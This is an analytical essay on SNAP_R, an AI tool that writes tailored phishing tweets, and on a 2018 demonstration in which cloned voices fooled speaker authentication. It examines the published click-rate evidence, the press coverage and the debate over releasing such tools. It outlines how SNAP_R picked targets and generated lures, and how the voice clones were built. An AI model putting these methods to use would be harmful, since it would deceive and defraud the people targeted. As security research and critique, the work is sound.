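# How John Seymour's AI phishing and voice-cloning demonstrations were received, and the argument over releasing such tools

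## What the 2016 phishing demonstration did and measured

SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance) is a program that writes Twitter messages meant to get particular people to click a link. John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the Baltimore security company ZeroFOX, presented it in Las Vegas in August 2016 and released its code. In 2018 Seymour, by then at the software company Salesforce, and his colleague Azeem Aqil showed that voice cloning (using recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them) could fool voice authentication, which checks identity by the sound of a voice. Both demonstrations are part of a longer argument about dual use, the problem that the same knowledge or tool can be used to help or to harm.

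Phishing means tricking someone into clicking a harmful link or giving up information by posing as someone trustworthy. Most phishers send the same message to many people and rely on the few who respond. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one person with facts about them. It works better but is slow. Seymour said it takes "tens of minutes per target" in MIT Technology Review's *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam* (2016). *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, the white paper for Seymour and Tully's talk, describes SNAP_R's aim as combining the reach of mass phishing with the success rate of spear phishing.

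ZeroFox (2016) scheduled the talk for 4 August at Black Hat, a security industry conference. Tully and Seymour (2016) repeated it two days later at DEF CON, a less formal gathering of hackers. They presented themselves as white hats, researchers who attack systems to improve their defence, and offered the program for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems or staff with its permission to find weaknesses. ZeroFox sells protection against phishing on social media, so it had a commercial reason to want the threat to look large. That is a reason to examine the numbers carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

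### How the program worked

SNAP_R started with a list of Twitter users and grouped them by public profile details such as follower count, account age and job titles like "CEO". It kept the users who seemed most likely to click or most valuable to an attacker. For each one, it chose the most frequent word in their recent posts as a topic, ignoring words like "the" and "of", and noted the hour when they usually posted. The finished tweet began with the target's username, which made it less likely that anyone else would click, and included a shortened link.

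Either of two kinds of language model could write the text. A Markov model chooses each word by how often it followed the current one in the training text, in this case the target's own tweets. It ignores everything before the current word, so its sentences often stop making sense. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that carries information forward from earlier in the sentence, so it can stay coherent for longer. Seymour and Tully trained theirs on more than two million tweets. The results were still rough. In one sample that MIT Technology Review printed, the sender told a stranger about being happy with a Microsoft Surface and added that there was "still time to sign up!", without making clear for what.

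Robbie Gallagher's earlier program, Honey-Phish, used a Markov model to write emails to scammers and got only 2 replies to 41 emails. Seymour and Tully blamed the unnatural English. They chose Twitter, where messages were short and people already wrote carelessly, because they expected clumsy text to stand out less there. By their own reasoning, then, their results depended partly on the choice of Twitter, which matters for every comparison below.

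### The 90-post test

In the first test, SNAP_R sent 90 posts to people who had used the hashtag #cat. Seymour and Tully measured the click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link. In their slides for *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, they reported a rate of 17%, or about 15 people, after two hours and somewhere between 30% and 66% after two days.

That range reflects doubt about which visitors were human, not a margin of error. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) explained that all of the links had recorded visits because automated programs follow links too. Social media sites, for example, open posted links to check them against blacklists. The raw click-through rate of 100% was therefore meaningless.

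Seymour and Tully looked at where each visit came from to tell people from crawlers. For 27 of the 90 links, or 30%, a visit had come through t.co, Twitter's own link service, and they took these visits to be real people clicking on Twitter's website. For about 32 more links, or 36%, no visit had come through t.co, but one had come from a country where they thought a crawler was unlikely to operate. Together, the two groups make up about 59 links, or 66%.

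The 30% figure is much better supported than the 66% one, which depends on a guess about which countries crawlers work from. Seymour and Tully neither listed the countries nor tested the guess. In their slides, they warned that the unknown visitors might be bots and that the rate "may be as high as 66%". In the white paper, they left out the warning and gave the range as the program's success rate. The 30% figure could also be too low, because a click from inside an app may carry no record of where it came from. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) noted the same gap for desktop email programs in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, a study of hijacked Google accounts.

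Seymour and Tully also did not report sampling error. For 27 clicks out of 90, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 40%, assuming the 90 people were a random sample of the population of interest. But they were users of one hashtag about cats, so it is unknown how the staff of a bank would have responded.

The white paper also describes a second measure, which used tweets that carried a question instead of a link and counted a reply as a stand-in for a successful theft of information. The questions came from a DEF CON contest in extracting information from people. Seymour and Tully published no reply rate, either there or in 2018. They also gave no separate results for the Markov model and the LSTM, and the test had no comparison group. Sending another 90 posts with a stock message to users of the same hashtag would have shown how much the tailoring added.

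### The contest with a human

The nearest thing to such a comparison was a two-hour race in July 2016 between SNAP_R and a journalist, an episode that Forbes' *Who's Better At Phishing Twitter, Me Or Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) described from the loser's side. Gizmodo later named him as Thomas Fox-Brewster. SNAP_R ran without its scheduling feature, so it posted straight away and did not wait for each target's busiest hour. Seymour and Tully again waited two days before counting clicks. They published two versions of the human's result:

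| | SNAP_R | Human, 2016 slides | Human, 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 819 | about 200 | 129 |
| Posts per minute | 6.85 | 1.67 | 1.075 |
| Clicks | 275 | 49 | 49 |
| Clicks per person targeted | 33.6% | 24.5% | 38.0% |

SNAP_R got more than five times as many clicks as the human. Which of them did better per message depends on how many people the human targeted, and the published versions differ on that number. SNAP_R's click rate was nine percentage points higher if the human had about 200 targets, but four points lower if the human had 129. Seymour and Tully did not explain the change. The figure of 129 seems more reliable because it is exact rather than rounded, and Gizmodo had printed it before the 2018 paper appeared.

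The evidence for the two gaps also differs in strength. If the program and the human were equally persuasive, a nine-point gap on the slides' figures would arise by chance only about once in eighty contests, while a four-point gap on the paper's figures would arise about one time in three. The 2018 figures therefore show no detectable difference per message, so they don't establish that the human was better. The program's only advantage in them is speed. Seymour and Tully wrote in the paper's abstract that their model could "outperform humans manually performing the same task", but their table supports this only for volume.

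The human was not spear phishing either. According to the slides, he copied and pasted messages to different hashtags, and the 2018 paper describes "pre-built messages" aimed at a group. A person pasting stock text did about as well per message as a program that tailored every tweet, which casts doubt on the idea that tailoring produced the clicks. The comparison involved only one journalist on one afternoon, so it proves little. He may have been good at judging what people click on, and SNAP_R was running without a feature that its makers considered important.

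The row of 275 and 49 is labelled "Click-throughs" in the slides but "Maximum Click-throughs" in the 2018 paper, which doesn't define the term. Since Seymour and Tully say they counted as in the first test, "maximum" probably refers to the generous count, which included visits judged human by their country. They also report that removing the scheduling "drastically reduces" the click-through rate, which supports this reading. A fall from the generous 66% to 33.6% would be drastic, but 33.6% is higher than the strict 30%. If this reading is right, the contest's 33.6% is an upper limit. The number of clicks that surely came from people was lower for both contestants, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much lower.

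### The comparison with ordinary phishing

Much of SNAP_R's reputation rests on comparisons with earlier phishing. The white paper compared SNAP_R's success rate of 30% to 66% with 5% to 14% for large-scale phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing, and the 2018 abstract described "tripling" the success of past email campaigns. The studies behind the comparison figures mostly measured something different from what the SNAP_R test measured.

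The 5% comes from *Phight Phraud* (2006), a Journal of Accountancy advice article that credited the US Federal Trade Commission with the estimate that about 5% of recipients "fall for the scheme and give information away". The white paper's other source is *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, who sent imitation phishing messages to users of an auction site and found that 11% (±3 points) followed a suspicious-looking link and then logged in. Both figures count only people who handed over information, whereas SNAP_R's successes would also include someone who clicked and then left.

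Bursztein and colleagues, whom the 2018 paper cites for a rate of 13.78%, measured an even later step. They took 100 phishing pages built on Google Forms and divided the number of forms submitted by the number of page views, so everyone in the denominator had already clicked. The 45% comes from the same study and is the rate for the most successful page; the rate for the least successful was 3%. It is neither a click-through rate nor a measure of spear phishing. The study was about "manual hijacking", in which a person rather than a network of infected computers exploits a stolen account, and perhaps the word "manual" caused the confusion.

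Studies that did count clicks make SNAP_R look less exceptional. *Phishing Messages Trick One in Five Employees Into Clicking* (Lemos, 2013) reported that the training firm ThreatSim found that 18% of the messages in a phishing campaign got a click on average. At the same Black Hat conference, the day before Seymour and Tully spoke, Zinaida Benenson presented experiments in which students received a link to party pictures from a person who did not exist. In one experiment, 20% of those who got the link by email clicked, against 42.5% of those who got it on Facebook, according to slides by Benenson (2017). The Facebook message used no machine learning, yet its click rate was well above SNAP_R's firmer figure. Changing the platform alone can apparently double the rate, although in Benenson's other experiment, with different students and a different message, more people clicked by email (56%)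 than on Facebook (38%).

SNAP_R's 30% is about one and a half times the 18% to 20% that these two email studies found, and the move to Twitter could account for the whole difference. Selecting targets may also have helped. Tully said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* that the program was "designed to only target people who are likely to click", which a bulk emailer doesn't do. In a later experiment, the researcher Michael Bossetta drew on SNAP_R's code to simulate an attack on Twitter users, as Bruns (2018) noted in *Replicating Spearphishing Methods in Scholarly Research*. About one in five of his 138 targets clicked, which is also lower than SNAP_R's rate.

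Tailoring can still work, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment with a control group. In 2005 researchers at Indiana University collected students' friendships from social networks and sent emails that seemed to come from a friend. *Social Phishing* reports that 72% of the recipients entered their university password on a fake site, compared with 16% when the same message came from a stranger. But a friend's name is a far stronger lure than a favourite word, and weaker kinds of personal detail may add nothing. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz found that including the recipient's name and username made no significant difference. SNAP_R's tailoring falls somewhere between these cases, but its tests had no control group, so they could not show how much the tailoring helped.

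### Consent

The people who received the test tweets had not agreed to take part. MIT Technology Review called those the program reached through the hashtag #Pokemon "unwitting subjects". The links were harmless and led to Google's home page, with the target's username added to the address so that Seymour and Tully could see who had clicked. Some people replied that the link was broken and asked for it again. For the live demonstration at the conference, by contrast, the slides invited volunteers to tweet with the hashtag #SNAP_R to receive an example.

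Researchers normally don't tell subjects that they are in a phishing study. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz explained that people who know become suspicious, which makes the measured rate a poor guide to real attacks. In exchange, researchers are usually expected to get outside review beforehand and explain the study to subjects afterwards. The Indiana team cleared its design with the university's review board, never stored a password, and told all 1,731 participants what had happened. It received 30 complaints, and some of the angrier students wanted the researchers fired.

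Seymour and Tully mention no ethics review or debriefing in either the white paper or the 2018 paper. The harm to any one person was slight, an unwanted tweet and an unnecessary visit to Google. Still, the program profiled these people from their posts, approached them from an account with an embellished profile and logged their clicks by username. People who never learn of a test also cannot ask to be left out of it, whereas seven people at Indiana did ask.

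## How the press reported SNAP_R

Thomas Fox-Brewster, the journalist who had lost the contest to SNAP_R, published the first coverage in Forbes in late July 2016, about ten days before the Black Hat talk. He wrote that AI could do criminal work "more efficiently than any human can manage", and that his own defeat had proved it. One journalist's two hours can't prove anything about every human, but "efficiently" was a fair word, since SNAP_R had collected more than five times as many clicks as he had in the same time. ISPR Presence News, a site that reposted MIT Technology Review's later story, reduced the contest to "the AI wins". The phrase didn't specify whether the program had won by writing better messages or only by sending more of them, and much of the later coverage was unclear on the same point.

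### Where the different figures came from

In the week of the conference, reporters cited success rates for SNAP_R ranging from 30% to two in three. Most of the variation seems to depend on whether they relied on the white paper or heard from Seymour and Tully in person. Reporters who interviewed the two men or heard them speak gave about a third. Network World's preview of the talk, which Computerworld also carried, gave 33%. Tom Simonite wrote "roughly a third" in MIT Technology Review, and Infosecurity Magazine gave 30% to 35%.

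Reporters who worked from the white paper saw a range of 30% to 66%, but not the slides' warning that some visitors might be bots. The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* and Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* put the top of the range in their headlines. Mott's *How Hackers Use A.I. to Trick You Into Clicking Sketchy Links* and Bisson's *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* gave both ends. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016), a short notice on the Canadian university's website, gave a different figure.

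| Outlet or writer | Rate given for SNAP_R | Against the white paper's 30% to 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Computerworld | about 33% | near the bottom |
| MIT Technology Review | roughly a third | near the bottom |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 30% to 35% | the bottom |
| The Register | two in three (headline and opening), 30% to 60% (further down) | the top at first, then the range with its top miscopied |
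| Engadget | two out of three | the top only |
| Mott | 30% to 66% | the full range |
| Bisson | up to 66% (summary), 30% to 66% (text) | the top first, then the full range |
| McGill University | 40% | inside the range, but a figure for something else |

The figure of "a third" more likely came from the contest than from the experiment behind the white paper's range. SNAP_R's rate in the contest was 33.6%, and Simonite described a test on people who had tweeted about Pokémon Go "last month", meaning July, when the contest took place. Neither Computerworld nor Infosecurity Magazine told readers which test had produced the number.

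The Register's article repeated the headline's claim in its first sentence, but further down it gave a top figure of 60%, not the white paper's 66%. It also compared SNAP_R with a "five-to-fifteen-per-cent-open-rate for spam tweets". The white paper's figures were 5% to 14%, and they were not open rates. Engadget printed the same rounded "five to 15 percent" alongside the same two thirds, which suggests that its writer had read The Register as well as the white paper. Engadget called the result "unbelievable" and treated it as evidence of "a serious vulnerability" in how people behave on social networks. Information Security Buzz, a site that collects comments from people in the industry, opened its page on SNAP_R with The Register's first two sentences, word for word. The two-thirds figure in all three places probably came from one reporter's reading of one range, though readers who saw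 it in all three might have thought it was well confirmed.

McGill University's notice wrongly gave 40% as SNAP_R's success rate. It linked to MIT Technology Review, where Seymour had given "roughly 40 percent" as the success rate of messages that people write by hand. Checking the figure against the white paper wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because 40% falls within the range given there. Bisson's article had a more obvious error, a missing hyphen in "5-14%", and a reader wrote in to point out that it gave ordinary phishing a success rate of 514%.

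General magazines followed in mid-August. A New Scientist report opened by warning that such a system could make clicking links "even riskier", and IT Security Guru carried that opening in *Scammer AI can tailor clickbait to you for phishing attacks* (2016). Bloomfield Knoble's *Caveat Empclicktwittor*, a marketing agency's blog post, names Sally Adee as the reporter and borrows some of her phrasing. At about the same time, the Atlantic published Andrew McGill's *The Twitter Bot That Sounds Just Like You* (2016). The title, which stresses imitation, fits only SNAP_R's Markov model, since the neural network was not trained on the target's own posts.

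### Gizmodo and the "better conversion rate"

A year later, in September 2017, Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* misreported the comparison, although its writer, George Dvorsky, had the correct numbers. He wrote that SNAP_R had beaten its "human competitors", though there was only one, and that it had sent more tweets "with a substantially better conversion rate".

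The next paragraph of the Gizmodo article said that SNAP_R reached "over 800" people and got 275 clicks, which is at most 34%, and that Fox-Brewster reached 129 and got 49, which is 38%. The human had the higher rate, but the gap is small enough to be chance, so it would have been accurate to say that the two did about equally well per message.

Dvorsky may have mistaken the number of clicks for a rate. Or he may have taken the numbers from one source and the claim from another based on the 2016 slides, where the human had about 200 targets and therefore a lower click rate. The claim spread to SoS-VO's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for security researchers that kept the original title and described spear phishing "at a significantly higher rate than a human". That is true of tweets per minute but unsupported for clicks per tweet, and the summary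 doesn't make clear which its writer meant.

Seymour had described the result much better before the talk. "It's slightly less effective but it's dramatically more efficient," he told Network World, in the article that Computerworld carried. He was comparing SNAP_R's 33% with 40% to 45% for manual spear phishing. The 45% matches a figure that the white paper took from the study of hijacked Google accounts. That study measured something else, so "slightly less effective" had weak support.

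The numbers in the same article better support "dramatically more efficient." Seymour and Tully estimated that writing one spear phishing email takes five to ten minutes. At that pace, a person could send 12 to 24 messages in two hours and, with a click rate of 40% to 45%, get about 5 to 11 clicks. SNAP_R got 275. Even if half of those came from crawlers, it would still have more than ten times as many clicks as the person.

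The apparent size of the advantage, however, depends on what the human is doing. Against Fox-Brewster, who pasted stock messages, it was less than sixfold. The two-hour race also leaves out the setup. Writing the program took about two months, and Seymour and Tully's slides list 5.5 days of training on a rented computer at 65 cents an hour, or about $86. This setup is done only once, so it matters less the more often someone uses the program.

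### Weapon, test tool or warning

The Register presented SNAP_R as a criminal weapon. Its headline had hackers "unleash" the tool, and its first sentence said "Twitter scammers" had a new weapon, which could leave a hurried reader thinking an attack was under way. It also reported that Seymour and Tully had called the program useful to "scammers, penetration testers, and staff recruiters". Their white paper lists penetration testing, recruitment and "social engagement" as possible uses, but not scamming. The Register mentioned only in its last line that the two had published the tool to raise awareness. Engadget also began with a "powerful new weapon", but explained further down that companies hire firms like ZeroFox to attack them with the methods real hackers would use.

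Network World gave the most space to SNAP_R's use in testing employees. Evan Blair, ZeroFox's chief business officer, told its reporter that companies could use the tool to find out how many of their staff would fall for phony tweets, and that many people had never thought a tweet could be a phishing message. The article also said that the tool's makers had built in a defect to hinder misuse.

Simonite wrote in MIT Technology Review that the experiment "could presage a worrying new kind of online attack". He was the only one of the conference-week reporters to print an outside expert's doubts. Mike Murray of the mobile security company Lookout called the idea "scary" but expected it to take some time to reach real attacks, because language software was still poor. Google's email app could suggest only one-sentence replies, and Murray said that if Google couldn't do better then he probably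 couldn't generate "a really good phishing e-mail". Tully didn't predict widespread criminal use soon either, but he answered that on Twitter "you don't need to have perfect English". His answer was about whether a machine could write a passable tweet, while Murray had been judging whether it could write a convincing email.

The experts quoted in Information Security Buzz were less careful. Jonathan Sander of Lieberman Software called SNAP_R the "inevitable result of bad guys catching up" in machine learning, although security researchers had built it. Asked whether such attacks would appear soon, Mark James of the antivirus company ESET answered "Yes definitely". He reasoned that criminals use whatever works, which is plausible but would apply equally to any new technique. Neither man questioned the click rate printed above his comments.

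By 2017 the warning was that hackers were already using AI. Gizmodo's title said that they had "already started", but the article said that they were "probably" doing so and that this was "hard to prove". The people it quoted disagreed with one another. Brian Wallace of the security company Cylance said hackers had used AI "for quite some time", and Marc Goodman, who wrote *Future Crimes*, said much the same. Deepak Dutt of Zighra, a mobile security startup, thought that some countries might be using it. Staffan Truvé of Recorded Future, a company that tracks threats, said that AI was not yet a standard tool for criminals because their old methods still worked.

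The disagreement was partly about what counts as AI. Goodman asked what people meant by the term, and he included a good deal of ordinary automation. Gizmodo also cited a poll Cylance took at Black Hat in 2017, in which 62% of respondents expected criminals to use AI for attacks within a year. Dvorsky was surprised that the share was so low. The question was about the coming year, so the answers are weak evidence of whether such attacks had already happened.

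Reporters were equally trusting about SNAP_R's novelty. The Register and Engadget both repeated the white paper's description of it as the "world's first" automated end-to-end spear phishing generator for Twitter. Neither mentioned a free tool released by Pedro Varangot of Core Security Labs, which impersonated a Twitter user and carried out automated, targeted attacks on that person's followers. Dark Reading's *Core Security Labs researcher releases code for spear phishing attacks on Twitter* (2010) had covered it. Automated spear phishing on Twitter was therefore not new in 2016, though Seymour and Tully could still defend their claim because SNAP_R also chose its targets and used machine learning to write the text.

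### What ZeroFox gained

ZeroFox stood to profit from the attention. The day before the talk, it put out a press release that announced a new research team and presented the talk as the team's debut. The release gave the company's conference booth number and described its product, a platform that watches social media for phishing and impersonation. It also claimed, without citing a source, that social media outdid email as a way into company networks "by a factor of 10x". Help Net Security's *ZeroFOX sets up research team to expose social media threats* repeated much of the release almost verbatim.

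Reporters mostly called ZeroFox a security company or gave only its name. The Register, Engadget, Infosecurity Magazine, MIT Technology Review and Computerworld did not mention that it sold protection against the kind of attack it was demonstrating. Blair made the sales argument more openly in an interview with The Cipher Brief, where he called social media "the biggest risk to corporate security today" and said that security teams had almost no view of it. Tully was more measured in the same interview. He said Twitter itself was not the weak point, because people can mistake a bot for a human on any medium.

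In May 2017 ZeroFox used SNAP_R in its marketing again. Its *Russia just used Trump's favorite social network to hack the US government* discussed a Time report that Russian operatives had sent more than 10,000 tailored messages with harmful links to US Defense Department staff. The company said the attack was no surprise, given what SNAP_R had shown, and ended by offering protection for "only $20/month". It gave no evidence that the attackers had used machine learning.

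This commercial interest doesn't account for the worst exaggerations. In interviews, Seymour gave the lower figure of about a third and conceded that handmade messages did better. Headline writers chose the figure of two in three, though ZeroFox's researchers share the blame because they had left the warning about bots out of the white paper those writers were using. Commercial interest also didn't determine what experts said. Nearly everyone quoted worked for a security vendor, including Murray and Truvé, who were the most skeptical.

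### Advice to readers

Most of the advice concerned shortened links, which The Register, Engadget and Mott all told people to avoid or beware of. This was hard to follow on Twitter because, as Engadget noted, the site shortened links automatically. Avoiding short links there meant avoiding nearly all links. Engadget also suggested looking out for poor grammar and irrelevant content, but Seymour and Tully had picked Twitter because its users tolerated bad grammar.

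Bisson gave the fullest advice. He told readers to be careful with links from strangers and to check an unfamiliar account's past posts for signs of a bot. He also recommended two-step verification and password managers, which should fill in a password only on the site it belongs to. These can help someone who has already clicked a link, a stage most of the coverage left out, but they don't protect against links that install harmful software. Against such links, James recommended a "multi-layered internet security product", which ESET sells.

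ZeroFox's *Black Hat Recap 2016* (2016) summed up the talk's message as a need to stop and think before clicking, as people had learned to do with email. Seymour and Tully's slides also gave a more specific defence. Setting an account to "protected" stops outsiders from reading its posts, which "defeats the tool". None of the conference-week reports mentioned this. The setting would have inconvenienced a private person little, but it was less useful to the executives and other prominent people whom SNAP_R ranked as valuable targets, because many of them were on Twitter to be read.

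## The 2018 report on malicious AI and the voice-cloning demonstration

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues discussed SNAP_R in a policy report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report surveyed the harm that criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included academics, staff of the AI company OpenAI and the security company Endgame, and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. They drew largely on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier, and admitted that they still disagreed about many things.

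### SNAP_R as evidence

Brundage and colleagues argued that attackers usually face a trade-off between the scale of their attacks and their effectiveness, such as between mass phishing and spear phishing. AI could weaken this trade-off, because a trained program can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and adding computers lets it do the task many more times. Attackers could then tailor messages in bulk, possibly without speaking the target's language, and go after people who aren't worth the effort today.

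Brundage and colleagues gave SNAP_R as their first example of "impressive and troubling proofs of concept". They wrote that it had tailored tweets to users' interests and achieved "a high rate of clicks to a link that could be malicious". They gave no figure, and so avoided the mistakes reporters had made. "A high rate" was fair, since even the stricter count of 30% is high for phishing. But they didn't tell policymakers that the main test had covered only 90 people and had no comparison group.

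SNAP_R showed that a program could quickly choose targets, write to them and get clicks without a person composing any of the messages. But the trade-off weakens only if automated messages keep the advantage that tailoring is supposed to bring, and SNAP_R's tests couldn't show that they did. In the contest with a journalist, his pasted stock messages did about as well per person targeted as the program's tailored tweets. If generic messages were as effective as tailored ones on Twitter, SNAP_R had no trade-off to weaken there.

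SNAP_R was the only AI system in the passage that anyone had tried on unsuspecting people. One of the neighbouring examples was the Russian attack on US Defense Department staff, which ZeroFox had already used in its marketing. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the attack probably took a lot of time and could have gone further with automation, if the hackers hadn't used it already. The attack shows that someone wanted tailored phishing at scale, but it may equally show that a determined state can do it by hand. Another example, spam written in the style of a whole community, was only a concept. Several more came from experiments in which programs learned to hide malicious software from security tools.

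The argument rested mostly on general reasoning about how automation affects costs, not on SNAP_R alone. Brundage and colleagues said they knew of "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks", and that the publicly disclosed uses of AI for attack had so far been experiments by white hats. They added that such evidence would be hard to recognise, because a successful phishing email may look the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

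The 2018 report was less careful in saying that expert opinion "seems to agree" that such attacks would come soon if they hadn't already. It relied on the Cylance poll that Gizmodo had also cited, but more than a third of the respondents had not predicted AI attacks within a year, and they were conference visitors, not necessarily experts. An appendix more cautiously called many of the concerns about AI and cyberattacks "hypothetical" and suggested organised test attacks to find out how well the methods worked in practice. SNAP_R gave more reason to run such tests than to predict their results.

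The reference list also contains a 2017 paper by Filar, Seymour and Park about a chat interface for security staff. The Seymour on that paper is R.J. Seymour, not John Seymour.

### How much to publish

AI researchers usually publish their methods, and many also publish their source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings. Computer security offered a precedent in responsible disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw about it before making it public. Brundage and colleagues proposed no rule. They stressed the benefits of openness and warned that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real aim was to protect themselves from competitors.

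One idea was for researchers to consider before publication what might happen if a capability became widely available, and then decide how much to share. The appendix set out a scale running from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps), to source code with trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher shares, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. This helps both criminals and honest researchers, so holding back also slows useful work. Some groups take an intermediate approach, publishing code without the settings that make it work properly.

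Another idea was for a central provider to run the system on its own computers and let customers use it without seeing the code. The provider could forbid malicious use and limit how fast anyone uses the service, which might make automated spear phishing unprofitable. But attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The provider would also gain power, and some people at the Oxford workshop thought concentrated power was the greatest threat from AI.

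Researchers could instead share dangerous capabilities only among trusted groups, much as companies exchange information about cyberattacks through industry centres. Members might have to show good security and accept random inspections. If they studied a capability and found no harm in spreading it further, they could publish it. Brundage and colleagues did not settle who would qualify or how rivals would learn to trust one another. Such sharing is one kind of limited release, which means publishing only part of a tool or a weakened version, or giving the full version only to vetted users.

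The 2018 report described restrictions on code as unlikely to be enough. Some researchers wouldn't comply, and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted, so restrictions would mainly affect less capable attackers. The report didn't say whether Seymour and Tully were right to release SNAP_R's code, which had by then been public for 18 months.

The 2018 report gave voice cloning as its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. Lyrebird, a Canadian startup, was reportedly about to offer it as a service, which the report called "ripe for potential criminal applications" such as automated spear phishing and disinformation. The report also acknowledged that openness could help white hats, for example in penetration testing. Bruce Schneier, a widely read writer on security, had worried about the same company nine months earlier in *Forging Voice* (Schneier, 2017).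 He thought the larger danger would be real-time forgery, with an attacker posing as someone the victim knows over the telephone. "I don't think we're ready for this," he wrote, since people identify one another by voice all the time.

### Breaking voice authentication

Six months after the report, John Seymour and his Salesforce colleague Azeem Aqil tried voice cloning against software that identifies speakers. They presented the work, *Your Voice is My Passport*, at Black Hat on 9 August 2018 and at DEF CON the next day. Seymour and Aqil (2018) promised to show that free machine learning models and a limited budget were enough to fool "standard speaker recognition and voice authentication systems". The title comes from the 1992 film *Sneakers*, in which thieves secretly record a man saying his passphrase and play it back to open a locked door. The investment firm Charles Schwab used a very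 similar phrase to let customers into their accounts by telephone.

Seymour and Aqil wanted an attack that someone could build in no more than days or weeks, without a server farm or a doctorate in data science. In the DEF CON version, recorded on video as TIB AV-Portal's *Your Voice is My Passport*, they described two ways of making the cloned speech.

For the first, they used Lyrebird. A customer recorded 30 sentences chosen by the company, and the service generated new speech in that voice. They trained Apple's assistant Siri and a public test version of Microsoft's speaker recognition service to recognise their own voices, then played both systems cloned speech. In the recorded demonstration, Microsoft's service accepted Seymour's real voice saying "my voice is stronger than passwords", rejected a different sentence, apparently rejected Aqil as well, and then accepted the clone. The test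 was small, but the rejections show that the service wasn't simply accepting everyone, a check that SNAP_R's tests lacked.

Lyrebird worked well for Seymour's voice and failed for Aqil's. It also hindered attackers, whether or not the company intended it to, because an impostor would have to get the victim to read out 30 particular sentences. That is harder than the trick in *Sneakers*. Central access was thus working roughly as Brundage and colleagues had hoped, since the service was easy to use on one's own voice but awkward to use on anyone else's.

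Seymour and Aqil's second method removed this obstacle by using free software, an open-source version of Google's text-to-speech system Tacotron, with recordings of Seymour's public talks from YouTube. Such systems normally needed about 24 hours of transcribed speech from one person, but after discarding applause, noise and hesitation, Seymour and Aqil had five to ten minutes. They altered the speed of the recordings to multiply this about thirtyfold, to between two and a half and five hours, which was still far too little. They therefore used transfer learning, in which a model first learns a general task from plentiful data and then adapts to a narrower one. Their model learned to speak from large public collections of other people's voices and then learned to sound like Seymour.

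The claim about free models depends on the second method, but the evidence for that method is weaker. Seymour and Aqil said its output was good enough "to start breaking" voice systems, but less consistent than Lyrebird's. They played a line adapted from *The Godfather*, which sounded more like Seymour than the unadapted model did, but they didn't show either system accepting it. They gave no success rate for either method and didn't say how many attempts they made.

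They also hadn't tested Schwab or any other bank. Siri uses voice recognition to check for its owner's voice before responding, but Seymour and Aqil noted that Apple and Google never seemed to call their features "authentication". Microsoft did, but its service was still in testing. It was reasonable to suspect that banks were vulnerable too, though a bank might have had better software or further checks.

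The basic finding was not new either. New Scientist's *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (2018) reported that Nitesh Saxena, a researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had fooled voice authentication systems 80% to 90% of the time in 2014. He used voice morphing, which converts an attacker's speech into the victim's voice. According to the university, this also needed only a few minutes of recordings. So the claim that Seymour and Aqil had put more people at risk "than previously thought" holds only in comparison with text-to-speech, which usually required 24 hours of recordings. They did add a demonstration that two people outside a speech laboratory could assemble the attack from publicly available parts in about a month.

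They treated recognition and authentication as separate problems. Software that is good at telling which member of a household is speaking may still be bad at detecting attempts to deceive it. They therefore recommended using voice only as a "weak signal" within multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof. For example, a customer might read out a temporary code so that the system could check both the code and the voice. They mentioned devices for detecting artificial speech but advised skepticism because they expected an arms race between forgers and detectors.

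### Coverage and code

Reporters again differed on the most important number, the amount of audio an attacker needed. Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own* said "a few hours of audio samples", not the five to ten minutes given at DEF CON. It also reported that Seymour had avoided transcription by reading prepared text aloud, but in the talk he and Aqil said they had transcribed the YouTube recordings by hand in about an hour. The reporter may have confused this method with Lyrebird's, which did use prepared sentences read aloud. The article was otherwise careful about the evidence, saying that Lyrebird's output had fooled Microsoft's service and that the free software's output "should be enough" to do the same.

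G5 Cyber Security's *Black Hat 2018*, a summary of a report by the news site Threatpost, was bolder. It carried the headline "Voice Authentication is Broken, Researchers Say" and described how easily one could spoof a voice "well enough to access protected accounts", though Seymour and Aqil had not broken into anyone's account. It also turned their advice into a warning not to use voice authentication at all, when they had suggested keeping it as one check among several.

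PYMNTS's *Making Voice Biometrics Harder To Hack* (2018) was the most skeptical. The payments trade publication said that the phrase "minimal effort", which Aqil had explained to PC Magazine, was true only by "the world's most generous definition". Seymour and Aqil's work had in fact been long and partly specialised, but an attacker repeating their method would have less to do because they wouldn't have to discover it. PYMNTS also wrongly said that the pair had convinced Microsoft's software that a machine voice was human. The software checked whose voice it was, not whether the speaker was a person.

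PYMNTS also interviewed Brett Beranek of Nuance, a seller of voice authentication whose customers held about 300 million voiceprints. He conceded that a determined forger could copy the sound of a voice, but argued that speech habits such as cadence and choice of phrase were harder to copy, and that fraudsters had recognisable habits too. This defence makes sense for a long conversation with a call centre, but it helps much less when the customer says one fixed sentence to a machine, which is the case Seymour and Aqil had tested.

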